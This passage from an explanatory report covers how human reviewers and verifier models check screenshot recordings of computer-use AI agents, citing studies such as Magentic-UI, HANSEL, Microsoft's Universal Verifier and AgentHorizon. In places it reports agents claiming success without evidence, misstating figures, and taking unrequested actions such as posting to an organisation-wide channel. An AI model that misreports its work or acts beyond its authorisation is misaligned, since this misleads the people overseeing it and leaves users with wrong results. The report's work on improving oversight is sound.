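Wang and colleagues' method covers the first three steps, except that for a click, their software goes back to before the mouse began to move and takes the last visually distinct frame. They chose an earlier frame because a pointer already resting on the button would give away the answer to the model they were training. A reviewer, however, wants to see the pointer on the button, and an earlier frame could also miss an advert that appeared late and moved the button.

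Merging events can also hide mistakes. If a scroll over an active quantity field changed 1 to 2, the software might merge it with the harmless scrolls around it. It might also merge two clicks on "Place order" into one double-click, although the shop could have received two orders. The software should therefore start a new entry whenever a field's value changes, and let the reviewer expand each merged entry into its original events.

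With a video, the reviewer can also see the movement around each selected action. Chronicle had a mode that played the two seconds before and after each event at 1.5 times normal speed and fast-forwarded through the rest. For 18 actions, the slower parts would take 18 × 4 / 1.5 = 48 seconds. That is enough time to notice a pop-up, but the reviewer would have to pause to read an order summary.

### Searching by text or image

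Search is most useful when the reviewer already knows what to look for. A text search for "DS-4410" finds every logged action and page that contains the part number. If the reviewer remembers only what a page looked like, images may work better. *ScreenTrack* (Hu and Lee, 2020) took screenshots at regular intervals and turned them into a time-lapse video. People could recognise a document or web page in the video and reopen it.

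Newer systems let people search screenshots with a written question. An embedding model converts the question and each screenshot into long lists of numbers, and the search returns the screenshots whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamEmbed*, sped up the conversion of screenshots by skipping blocks of the picture that look the same as a neighbouring block and reusing earlier calculations for blocks that have not changed. These two kinds made up 75.6 percent of all blocks in the agent screenshots they measured.

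The system was tested on the screen histories of two office workers and one agent. To produce the agent's history, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out 184 tasks on a simulated person's computer. A language model split the tasks into 787 shorter recordings, with 55,900 screenshots in all. The scores below are the share of relevant recordings with at least one screenshot in the first ten results.

| Method | First worker | Second worker | Agent | Seconds to process a screenshot |
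|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of text recognised in the screenshots | 58.6% | 56.7% | 35.3% | About 0.3 |
| Best search based on recognised text | 78.6% | 78.7% | 53.2% | 0.62–0.69 |
| Full processing of every screenshot | 83.4% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 2.33–2.34 |
| StreamEmbed | 82.1% | 83.3% | 57.6% | 0.63–0.84 |

StreamEmbed was almost as accurate as full processing and about as fast as the best text search. But all the methods did much worse on the agent's history than on the workers', possibly because many of the agent's 787 recordings were parts of the same task and looked alike. A larger model, which took about eight times as long as StreamEmbed, reached only 61.9 percent. When a question needed evidence from several of the agent's recordings, StreamEmbed found 39 percent of them.

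Even after a successful search, the reviewer may still have to look for the decisive frame. The agent's recordings averaged 71 screenshots, and finding any one of them counted as a hit, so the scores measure how often the search found the right episode, not the decisive frame. The questions were about known events, such as which return date the user had entered for a flight. They did not test whether a search can find a mistake nobody has described.

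Image search also keeps some details that text recognition loses, such as which option is selected. But Ko and colleagues store only one list of numbers for the whole screen, so their system is unlikely to separate two checkout pages that differ only in whether the quantity is 1 or 2. Comparing the form's values is still a better way to tell such pages apart.

The processing times come from a computer with an Apple M2 Pro chip. At 0.63 seconds each, 300 screenshots take just over three minutes, compared with almost 12 minutes for full processing. An office with 1,000 such runs a day would need 52.5 hours of processing daily, which would require three of these machines. Screenshots taken once per step may differ more from each other than those in the test, which were taken five seconds apart, leaving less to reuse. Memory is a smaller problem. Ko and colleagues estimate that an index of 2.1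 million screenshots, about a week's worth for this office, needs 0.13 gigabytes.

### Which frames to open in a 300-step run

Suppose the office gives the agent a list of eight spare parts to buy from three shops for no more than 300 euros in total. The agent must have them delivered to the company's new address, save the three invoices and email a summary to the office manager. The run takes an hour and 300 steps.

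An agent's log is already much more compact than a raw recording of a person, so merging removes less. Say the software drops 20 waits, merges 25 repeated scrolls into their neighbours, and joins 35 clicks on a field with the typing that follows. That leaves 220 actions. With one picture before the first action and one after each, the reviewer would still have 221 pictures to look at. Ranking by consequence reduces them to 18:

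| Frames | Position in the run | Reason to open them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before step 1 | Shows old items in a basket and the account in use |
| 4 | Before "Add to basket" at steps 34, 71, 139 and 214 | The shop offered more than one version of the part |
| 3 | Before "Place order" at steps 104, 186 and 251 | Quantities, extras, total and delivery address |
| 3 | Settled page after each of those clicks | Shows whether the shop accepted the order |
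| 2 | Before and after step 163 | A request failed and the agent clicked "Add to basket" again |
| 1 | Invoices folder at step 281 | Shows whether all three files are there |
| 1 | Before "Send" at step 292 | Recipient, amounts and attachments |
| 1 | After step 300 | Shows the final state, to compare with the agent's report |
| 2 | Chosen at random from the rest | Checks whether the rules overlook anything |

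At 20 seconds each, the 18 pictures take six minutes to review. The three order summaries are the best place to start, because they combine the results of many earlier steps. If the second summary lists two of a part, the pictures around step 163 may explain why. The reviewer should also add up the order totals, because no single picture shows that the agent has exceeded the limit. Orders of 118.20, 97.50 and 91.80 euros all look reasonable, but together they cost 307.50 euros, which is over the limit.

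Each of the remaining 205 pictures has only about a 1 percent chance of being one of the two opened at random. The two are still worth opening because, over 100 runs, the office sees 200 moments that its rules treat as unimportant.

If a summary contains an error with no obvious cause, the reviewer can find its origin by repeatedly halving the run. Suppose a shop shows the delivery address at the top of every page, and in a 300-step run the address was right at the start but wrong at the end. The reviewer opens the picture after step 150. If the address is still right, the change came later, so the reviewer next opens the picture after step 225. Each picture halves the remaining stretch, so nine are enough for 300 steps, because 2⁹ is 512. The method requires a value that is visible throughout and stays wrong once it has changed.

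### When the wrong choice looks normal

Many keyframe programs look for large visible changes, which is a poor way to find a mistaken choice. Suppose the shop sells DS-4410 for wide dishwashers and DS-4401 for narrow ones, and the agent wrongly picks the narrow version at step 71. A product page opens, as it would have for the right part, and the rest of the order goes smoothly, so no visible change sets this choice apart.

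The table includes step 71 only because the software detected that the shop offered two versions. If the agent had mistakenly typed "DS-4401" into the search box, the search might have returned only one result, and the software would have had no reason to mark the choice. The reviewer could then catch the error only by comparing the order summary with the parts list. Wang and colleagues saw a related failure in their own agents, which sometimes inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the action correct.

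An early setting can also affect a later result without changing much on the screen. Grossman and colleagues found that two thumbnails were sometimes identical even though the picture's layers had changed, so Chronicle showed the state of the layers beside them. When a user pointed to an edit on the timeline, Chronicle also highlighted the earlier settings that had affected that edit. Similarly, a recording of an agent placing an order could link "Place order" back to the steps that set the address, the delivery method and any search filters.

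Some mistakes involve no action. If a shop has already ticked the box for a paid guarantee and the agent leaves it ticked, the log has no entry to mark. Actions with no visible effect can also be a sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues report that their agents sometimes repeated an ineffective action indefinitely. A program that looks for visible changes would miss every attempt, so a separate rule should mark repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged.

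A safer method starts from the reviewer's list of what the task requires and selects, for each item on the list, the last screenshot that shows it before the agent places the order.

An office can test how it selects pictures by using old runs with known errors. If the selected pictures show the error in 15 out of 20 runs, reviewers who see only those pictures can find at most 75 percent of the errors. If they recognise 80 percent of the errors shown, they will find 60 percent of all the errors (0.75 × 0.8).

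## Judging from the record whether the task was done

A reviewer who is looking at the right pictures can still accept a wrong result. The last calculation assumed 80 percent, which may be optimistic. In one of the closest experiments so far, people who reviewed finished runs recognised about half of the wrong answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the work.

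### Errors that Magentic-UI's users missed

Magentic-UI is a research program from Microsoft in which a person and an agent work on a task together. One side of the screen lists the plan, each action and short summaries. The other shows the live browser and keeps screenshots from the run. Clicking an action opens its screenshot. When the agent finishes, it adds an answer that sums up its work.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report three studies of this program, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They began by watching people use it. Participants ran three tasks at once, could change the plan or take over the browser, and decided for themselves when to stop. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, these were the results:

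| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's basket | 1 of 9 | An extra item was missing |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll through the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find |

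In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

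Some participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway. Another knew the list contained only five of the six recipes and considered that "probably good enough". An employee can make that choice about their own task, but a reviewer who sees the record a week later may not know what the employee would accept.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

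These error rates reflect both the agent's mistakes and people's failure to catch them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then studied review separately by giving 12 people finished runs and asking whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of the 12 had taken part before. All participants could answer yes, no or "insufficient information", and for some tasks "insufficient information" counted as correct.

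The full record was always available, along with one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the main actions as connected boxes. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the assumptions behind the answer and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
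|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification display may have had easier ones. But with every display, people were much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

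The researchers made the summaries by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed a tick. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This extra checking may help explain why they took longer and caught more errors with the specification display.

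### When a reasonable process hides a wrong result

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's process. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Others were reassured because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. But an agent can visit the right website, apply sensible filters and still copy the wrong number from the last page. That error is easy to miss in a flowchart, where the sensible steps stand out.

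Looking at the agent's process does help when the agent has skipped something. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer on a website had a child, as the task required. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat view of finished runs with a workflow view. People who saw the workflow remembered 94 percent of the agent's major steps, significantly more than those who saw the chat. In the hardest task, the workflow exposed a missing connection between two steps that was hard to detect from the final output.

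A list of steps therefore shows what the agent left out more reliably than it shows whether each step worked. The steps in the door-seal run look equally reasonable whether the shop sends one seal or two.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking its icons opened the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four in this interface and four in a version of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks, and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

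They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values and applies a small correction for sample size. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the ordinary one. The spread was about 61.7 seconds and the correction 0.97:

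*g* = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the saving could be chance. Accuracy rose slightly, from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments were on right answers, which participants rejected less often with the new interface. They also felt surer about the 11 wrong answers they accepted with it.

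The green ticks may have added to this confidence, because they repeated the agent's claims. Participants also tended to check parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

All three studies were small, and the participants were technology employees who already knew about agents. The finished runs came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken. The review tasks were questions with a right or wrong answer, and none involved checking a purchase. Wrong answers were far more common than in most offices, which probably made them easier to catch.

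Even so, the results give a rough idea of how reliable a reviewer's verdict is. Across both interfaces, participants rejected 26 of 48 wrong answers and accepted 46 of 48 right ones. If an office's reviewers did equally well on 1,000 runs with 50 failures, they would catch about 27 failures, miss 23, and reject about 40 successful runs. About 2.5 percent of the runs they passed would be failures, compared with 5 percent of all runs. Most of the runs they rejected would have succeeded, so someone should check a rejected order again before cancelling it.

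### Reopening the pages the agent used

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. They then built a program that picks out the pages behind the answer and reopens them in a browser, with the agent's search terms and filters in place, so the reviewer can change a wrong filter and see what happens.

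Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and had to supply the correct answer themselves. They succeeded in 46 of 56 attempts with HANSEL and in 42 of 56 with a chat that linked to the agent's sources. Successful attempts took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the chat. Participants also reported less effort with HANSEL.

The program missed about 14 percent of the relevant pages in a separate test, and a reopened page shows current prices, which may differ from those the agent saw. The program also repeats some of the agent's clicks to restore each page. This is usually harmless for a search but could be risky for an order, so a reviewer of the door-seal run should open the shop's order page directly.

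### Checks that could not reveal the mistake

People can check a lot and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, a mistake the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew these tests covered only basic functions.

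They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had checked the code beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often in ways that could not expose the defect, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.

One billing program, for instance, ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the mistake, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants checked something specific to the requirements in 40 tasks, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

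These percentages don't apply to recordings of computer-use agents. The participants could run the code again with different inputs, whereas a reviewer can't repeat a purchase to see what happens. The participants also had to fix the defect, not just notice it, and success rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

The difference between general and specific checks should also apply to computer-use agents, because it doesn't depend on programming. For the door-seal order, clicking through every screenshot is a general check, while reading the quantity on the order page is a specific one, because a double order would fail it. Knowledge of the subject may matter too. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven and six people in these groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference,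 so someone who knows about purchasing may be a better reviewer of orders than someone who knows about agents.

A recent failure also seemed to make people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the effect is real, an office that plants known failures among its recordings should spread them through the day.

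### What screenshots add to a verdict

Checking programs also wrongly mark some runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that the checking programs of five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concluded that 23 of these verdicts (15.3 percent) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had succeeded but the program had not accepted the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible. One, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. Five more recordings did not contain enough evidence for a verdict.

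Two AI models judged the runs from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. When the researchers removed the screenshots, one model changed 12 verdicts and the other 13. Among the runs recorded as failures, the number of successful ones they identified fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. The drop suggests that the text alone often lacked evidence that an agent had succeeded, although a changed verdict is not always a worse one and the researchers didn't test people without screenshots.

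Screenshots also helped explain the 122 real failures. In 36 of them, the main fault was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The audit included no runs that the benchmarks had passed, so it can't show how often their checking programs pass a failed run.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two groups of people also reviewed 104 of these runs by stepping through the screenshots. Neither group saw the other's verdicts or the models'. The two groups agreed on 85.6 percent of the runs, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.59.

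Kappa is lower because it allows for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 out of 100 runs. If they picked those runs at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had passed half the runs, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

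In the audit, the groups disagreed on 15 of the 104 runs even though they had the screenshots. The kappa of 0.59 implies that they would have agreed on about 65 percent of the runs by chance. The sample deliberately included every run on which the two models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, so agreement on ordinary runs may be higher.

A high kappa doesn't mean that the verdicts are right, because two reviewers who both believe a false log can agree on the wrong verdict. Researchers also use kappa to compare a program's verdicts with people's, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. An office can use kappa to test its instructions for reviewers by having two people judge the same 50 runs separately. If they often disagree, the instructions may be too vague.

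### A procedure for reviewing a run

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but it addresses the errors in these studies:

1. **Write the requirements from the instruction before opening the record.** Include what the employee takes for granted, such as delivery to the current office.
2. **Find the frame that shows each requirement.** Write down the value as well as the time, because a tick alone does not show what the reviewer saw.
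3. **Mark each requirement as met, contradicted or not shown.** Check the last group outside the recording.
4. **Look for effects that nobody requested.** Go through the whole action log for purchases, messages, deletions and changed settings.
5. **Read the agent's report last, and compare it with the list.** The same goes for a model's verdict, since reviewers sometimes change their minds after reading a model's reasons.

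A useful requirement is specific enough that a screenshot can show it wasn't met. In one of Microsoft's sample tasks, an agent has to enter five products in an inventory system, each with a name, part number, quantity, price and supplier. "The products are in the system" is too vague a requirement for this task, because the reviewer needs to check 25 values and confirm that there are exactly five new entries.

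The most useful frame for judging whether a task was done may come before the last one. Sun and colleagues describe a long desktop recording that all but one judge passed because the agent had exported the finished file. An earlier preview showed the text at the top instead of in the centre.

With the third mark, reviewers don't have to guess. *COGENT* (2026), which tests programs that imitate software users, similarly classes runs as successful, failed or unverifiable and reports the unverifiable ones separately. In an office, a run fails if the record contradicts any essential requirement. It passes only if every requirement is met and the agent did nothing harmful along the way. All other runs stay open until someone checks further.

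To check for unrequested effects, *Fara-1.5* suggests asking whether the user explicitly authorised every irreversible action the agent took, and whether the user supplied all the personal information the task needed. If a form required a telephone number and the user never gave one, the reviewer should find out where the agent got the number it entered.

### Applying the procedure to the door-seal order

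Suppose the only record of the order is the six screenshots and the action log, and the address field was still empty when the employee took over in round 4. The reviewer's list might look like this:

| Requirement | Best picture | What it shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop accepted an order | Confirmation page, round 5 | An order number | Met |
| The order is for one DS-4410 | Checkout form, round 3 | One DS-4410, before the takeover | Not shown for the final order |
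| The total is no more than 40 euros | Checkout form, round 3 | 31.50 + 4.90 = 36.40 euros, before the takeover | Not shown for the final order |
| The seal will go to the current office | None | The address field was empty in round 3 | Not shown |
| A readable invoice is in the Invoices folder | List of downloads, round 6 | The name of a PDF | Not shown |

The process looks reasonable and nothing in the pictures conflicts with the five requirements, but the pictures confirm only one of the five. The reviewer therefore leaves the verdict open and checks the shop's order page and the PDF. Suppose the order page lists one DS-4410 for 36.40 euros, to be sent to the old office, and the invoice is readable and in the right folder. Four requirements are then confirmed, but the address is wrong, so the run has failed. The office can correct the address if the shop hasn't sent the parcel yet. Who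 or what entered the wrong address is a separate question.

The reviewer then looks for effects the employee didn't request. The order page would list any paid guarantee, and the account settings may show a newsletter subscription or a saved card. The employee had asked the agent to buy the seal, so it had permission to place the order. The log shows that the agent clicked the first of two versions without asking. If both have the part number DS-4410, the reviewer can't tell from the instruction which one the employee wanted and has to ask.

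## Having a model read the screenshots first

An office with 1,000 runs a day doesn't have time to apply that procedure to each one. Instead, a verifier model can read every record and send a person only the runs it rejects. A person then sees a failure that the verifier passed only if the run is in the random sample or is high-risk, because people review those runs anyway. How many failures the verifier passes depends partly on the model and partly on which screenshots it receives.

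### Which screenshots the model gets

The cheapest design gives the model the instruction, the actions and the last screenshot. For the door seal, that screenshot shows the browser's list of downloads, which includes an invoice but no quantity or price. Adding a few earlier frames helps with some runs. Sun and colleagues, who built VeriCUA, report that a judge did better on difficult recordings when it received more of the final frames, though its accuracy on the larger collection changed only modestly.

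The verifier that comes with WebVoyager, a set of website tasks, gives the model all the screenshots at once, along with the agent's final answer. If there are too many, it keeps only the last 30 by default. Giving the model everything works for a short run, but a long one can contain more than a model can process. *SeekJudge* (2026) adds that when a model gets the whole run at once, the decisive screenshot competes with many others.

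Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried to avoid both problems with a verifier called WebJudge. A model first lists the task's key points, such as a restaurant's location and rating. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The final judgment uses the key points, the action log and only those screenshots that reach a set score. Xue and colleagues left out the agent's final answer because it often contains invented claims. WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on about 85 percent of runs.

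A single ranking can still drop evidence. Several screenshots of the product page might score 4 or 5, while the only screenshot of the delivery address scores 3 and falls below the cutoff. A verifier can prevent this by ranking the screenshots separately for each requirement.

Early verifiers passed many failed runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model-based judges on 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts. None reached 70 percent precision, meaning that more than 30 percent of the runs each judge passed had actually failed. Extra material did not always help. One small model was slightly less precise with the final screenshot and accessibility tree together than with the screenshot alone. The judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

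### How Microsoft's Universal Verifier works

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which Microsoft published in April 2026, describes a verifier that ranks screenshots by requirement. A typical run in Microsoft's logs had 47 screenshots and three requirements, and checking it took 65 calls to a model:

| Step | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | A model writes a scored list, or rubric, from the instruction alone, then checks that no item depends on another | 2 |
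| 2. First score | The model scores the list from the action history, without pictures | 1 |
| 3. Relevance | The model scores each screenshot against every requirement | 47 |
| 4. Selection | Software keeps up to five screenshots for each requirement | 0 |
| 5. Evidence | The model writes down what each selected screenshot shows | 10 |
| 6. Conditions and assumptions | The model drops requirements that turned out not to apply and corrects assumptions that the screenshots contradict | 2 |
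| 7. Second score | The model scores the list again, and the pictures override the agent's claims | 1 |
| 8. Side effects | The model looks for consequential actions that nobody requested | 1 |
| 9. Outcome | The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done | 1 |

The calls in steps 3 and 5 can run at the same time, so the wait is much shorter than for 65 calls in a row.

The first step writes the requirements from the instruction alone because an earlier version wrote and scored them in one call, and the model tended to choose requirements that the agent had already met. The model also invented requirements. In one task, the user wanted a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old list also included ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't requested, and the agent failed for omitting them. It passed with the new list. Microsoft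 attributes roughly half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people to better requirements.

For the door-seal order, the relevance scores in step 3 might look like this, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Screenshot | One DS-4410 | Total within 40 euros | Current office address | Invoice saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results page | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product page | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkout form | 9 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
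| Confirmation page | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| List of downloads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If a screenshot scores above 7 for a requirement, the software can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. Here the checkout form replaces the results page as evidence of the part number. When two screenshots tie, the software uses the later one because it probably shows the more recent state. A person can use the same table as an index. The scores for the address are low, so the recording may not settle that point.

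Scoring the list twice helps expose claims the agent made without evidence. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning program had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, although the page it had opened gave 2.8 percent. A person skimming the screenshots could easily miss the discrepancy.

The verifier gives separate results for the process and the outcome. If the shop had sold out of door seals and the agent had clearly said so, the agent could get full marks for the process, but the outcome would be a failure. An office needs the outcome result to know whether someone still has to order the part, and the process score to decide whether the agent needs fixing.

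### How often the verifier agrees with people

Microsoft tested the verifier on runs by its own small agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106. The two sets form a public benchmark called CUAVerifierBench. The table compares the verifiers' verdicts on the outcome with people's. A false alarm is a successful run that the verifier judged a failure.

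| Verifier and model | Kappa, in-house | False passes | False alarms | Kappa, Browserbase | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

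The rows with GPT-5.2 give the fairest comparison because all three verifiers use the same model. The newer model greatly reduced the older designs' false passes but also made them reject more successful runs. The Universal Verifier still had a higher kappa on both sets, which suggests that its design helps, as Microsoft argues.

The in-house result probably makes the verifier look better than it is, because its designer used those 140 runs to improve it. The Browserbase set is a better test, but the published rates imply that only about 18 of its 106 runs succeeded. The 31 percent false-alarm rate therefore represents only five or six false alarms.

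The choice of model also affects both error rates. On the in-house runs, scoring with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2 cut false alarms from 28 to 14 percent but raised false passes from zero to 12 percent. An office short of reviewers might prefer GPT-5.1 for routine searches and GPT-5.2 for orders.

### Why people changed their verdicts

Browserbase's annotators judged each run twice. First they saw the instruction, the verifier's list of requirements without its scores, and the record. Then they saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. In the second stage they changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6 percent), 31 of them from success to failure.

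The kappa of 0.58 measures the verifier's agreement with verdicts that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's. In a separate comparison, kappa rose from 0.39 before annotators saw the verifier's reasons to 0.63 afterward. The verifier's verdicts stayed the same, so the rise came from annotators changing theirs. The published rates imply that the verifier passed about 15 of the 106 runs, while the annotators' majority vote passed about 30 before they saw its reasons and about 17 afterward.

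One explanation is that the verifier found errors that people had missed. An annotator gave several examples. In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 applied all the right filters, but a cheaper car was still visible in the results. In another, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps and never gave it to the user. Anyone can check such errors in the record, and they resemble the ones that Magentic-UI's users missed.

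The other explanation is that people deferred to the verifier. The direction of the changes doesn't show whether they did, because annotators who already agreed with the verifier had little reason to change their minds, so almost any change would be towards its verdict. But the verifier and the majority disagreed on about 22 runs at first and still disagreed on about ten afterward, so people did not simply accept whatever it said.

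Some annotators may have adopted a stricter standard. In one task, an agent listed the services at several parcel collection points. The annotator first accepted the list because the services sounded normal for such places, then noticed that no screenshot showed them. The list may still have been correct. An office has to decide whether to reject every unsupported answer or only wrong ones.

The examples show that the verifier found at least some real errors, but the study can't distinguish these from cases where annotators simply deferred to it. Telling them apart would require showing annotators some wrong verdicts with convincing reasons. An office can do this by taking a few runs it has confirmed were successful, showing them to reviewers with convincing arguments that they failed, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

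Microsoft concludes that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. That holds for the later verdicts, where the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53. For the first verdicts, the annotators' kappa was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. Even 0.39 may overstate the verifier's agreement with people, because the annotators worked from the verifier's own list of requirements.

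Microsoft built both the verifier and the agent it judged. One of the five authors works at Browserbase, which also managed the annotators. An independent test would carry more weight, though these interests do not make the results wrong. Microsoft is releasing the code and labelled runs, which should make such a test easier.

### Searching long recordings with tools

Some verifiers let the model choose which screenshots to open. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long recordings of desktop work. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the instructions within each pair produced recordings in which someone competently did the wrong task. In one, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it correctly. The benchmark has 1,373 combinations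 of instruction and recording, with a median of 121 steps.

Some judges received all the screenshots in one request, each reduced to 512×332 pixels. The others used a coding agent's tools to search the action log and open the screenshots they chose. The scores below come from the 528 hardest cases. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successful runs accepted and the share of failed runs rejected, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

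| Model | Balanced accuracy, all screenshots at once | Balanced accuracy, with tools | False passes, with tools | False alarms, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | 76.0% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 34.6% | 24.7% |

GPT-5.5 did much better with tools, while Qwen did worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because image size and the software around the model also changed. For example, when GPT-5.5 used a different coding program, its score fell from 80.9 to 77.2 percent. An office should therefore test the exact combination of model and software it plans to use.

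GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording on average and cost 40 cents per recording, or about 400 dollars for 1,000 runs. A judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot, with no action log, did much worse. It scored 49.1 percent in a separate test on 524 cases, no better than guessing.

Harmful side effects were the hardest failures to identify. GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly classified 78 percent of the runs that missed the main goal, but only 24 percent of those that reached the goal and also did something harmful. No other model exceeded 12 percent. The judges may have rejected some of the other runs for a different reason, which these figures do not count. But Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the agent sent a project update to an organisation-wide channel, which the instruction had not asked for.

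These recordings show people at work, so they contain few of the loops and crashes common in agents' runs, and no false reports of success. Lù and colleagues also did not measure how well people judge the same cases, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model could replace a human reviewer.

### Sorting 1,000 runs

Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 runs failed, and the verifier has the error rates from the Browserbase set, 8 percent false passes and 31 percent false alarms. It passes 8 of the 100 failed runs and rejects the other 92. It also rejects 279 of the 900 successful runs. A person therefore reviews 92 + 279 = 371 runs, and the other 629 go through unreviewed.

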